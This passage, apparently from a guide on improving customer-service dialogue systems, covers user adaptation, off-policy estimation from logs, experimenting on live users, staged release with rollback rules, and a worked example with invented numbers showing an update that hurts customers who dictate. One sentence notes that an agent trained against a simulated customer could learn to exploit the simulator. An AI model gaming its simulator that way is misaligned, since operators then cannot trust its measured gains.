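Customers may also adapt to the system, which makes their logs a poor guide to how newcomers talk. Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Concept Form Adaptation in Human-Computer Dialog*, found that users of the Let's Go spoken dialogue system adapted to the way it stated times. They point out that a system could use this adaptation to guide users towards words it recognises well. *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* proposes studying adaptation on both sides by having the system and a simulated user repeatedly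 adjust to each other. A company could also test each update separately on customers' first conversations.

### Experiments on customers

Logs contain little evidence about choices that the current policy rarely makes. A standard correction for estimating a new policy's performance from these logs multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of making that choice, divided by the current policy's. If the current policy chooses a skill 1% of the time and the new one would choose it 50% of the time, each example counts fifty times, so a few lucky outcomes can make a bad update look good. If the current policy never makes the choice, the logs contain no examples of it.

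The system therefore has to try some unfamiliar choices, and customers bear the burden when these fail. *Joint On-line Learning of a Zero-shot Spoken Semantic Parser* (2018) lists controlling this extra burden among the main difficulties of learning from live users. The limits on Alexa's updates are one way to control it.

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) had the agent experiment without involving the user. The agent completes an office or research task once and receives one piece of feedback from the user. Later, it retries the task in isolated copies of the files and scores the new attempts itself, using that feedback as a guide. With two small language models, this produced larger gains than the other methods tested, including on unseen tasks, and preserved the models' general abilities. The users were simulated, and their feedback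 came from detailed marking criteria.

A company cannot return a real customer to the middle of a booking to test a different reply. It would need a simulated customer to continue the conversation from that point, and the agent could then learn to exploit patterns in the simulator's behaviour.

### Releasing an update in stages

Because each safeguard can miss something, a company should test every update before all its customers receive it:

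1. **Set aside test conversations.** Include behaviour that the system already handles, the new behaviour that the update should fix, and rare or seasonal cases. Keep all of them out of training.
2. **Test offline.** Compare the old and new versions on each type of behaviour, partly with simulated users that neither version trained with. Stop if an important group does worse.
3. **Expose a small share of customers.** Assign customers at random, and keep each one on the same version so that their experiences stay separate.
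4. **Write the rollback rule in advance.** Set the largest acceptable fall for each group as well as for the average. Roll back immediately after a serious error, such as a wrong payment.
5. **Keep a small comparison group on an older version.** This helps to separate the effect of updates from drift among customers, and reveals small losses that add up over several updates.

Amazon's self-learning process for choosing skills includes several of these steps. Experts set limits for the offline results, and if an update falls outside them, the release stops and a person investigates. Across four weekly updates, the offline estimates correlated strongly with live results (0.89), although the absolute values differed. The estimates correctly predicted that the fourth update would do worse than the third, but Amazon released it anyway because the predicted fall was within the limits.

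The following example uses invented numbers. A company gives each version 10,000 conversations, and a tenth of them are with customers who dictate their messages:

| Customers | Conversations per version | Old version succeeds | New version succeeds | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 9,000 | 80% | 83% | +3.0 (+1.9 to +4.1) |
| Dictate | 1,000 | 70% | 62% | −8.0 (−12.1 to −3.9) |
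| All | 10,000 | 79.0% | 80.9% | +1.9 (+0.8 to +3.0) |

The average clearly improves, but customers who dictate have 80 more failed conversations per thousand. Perhaps the update learned from typed logs, which contain few spoken self-corrections. A rule based on the average would allow the update to be released to everyone, but a rule that allows no group to fall by more than three points would require rolling it back, or at least keeping the old version for people who dictate.

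A smaller trial could miss the problem. With 1,000 conversations per version, only 100 would involve dictation, and the interval for the same eight-point fall would run from −21 to +5 points. The company couldn't conclude that the update was safe just because the fall wasn't statistically significant. Ruling out a three-point fall would take about 1,800 dictated conversations per version, or about 18,000 conversations in all per version, even if the two versions performed equally well in the trial.
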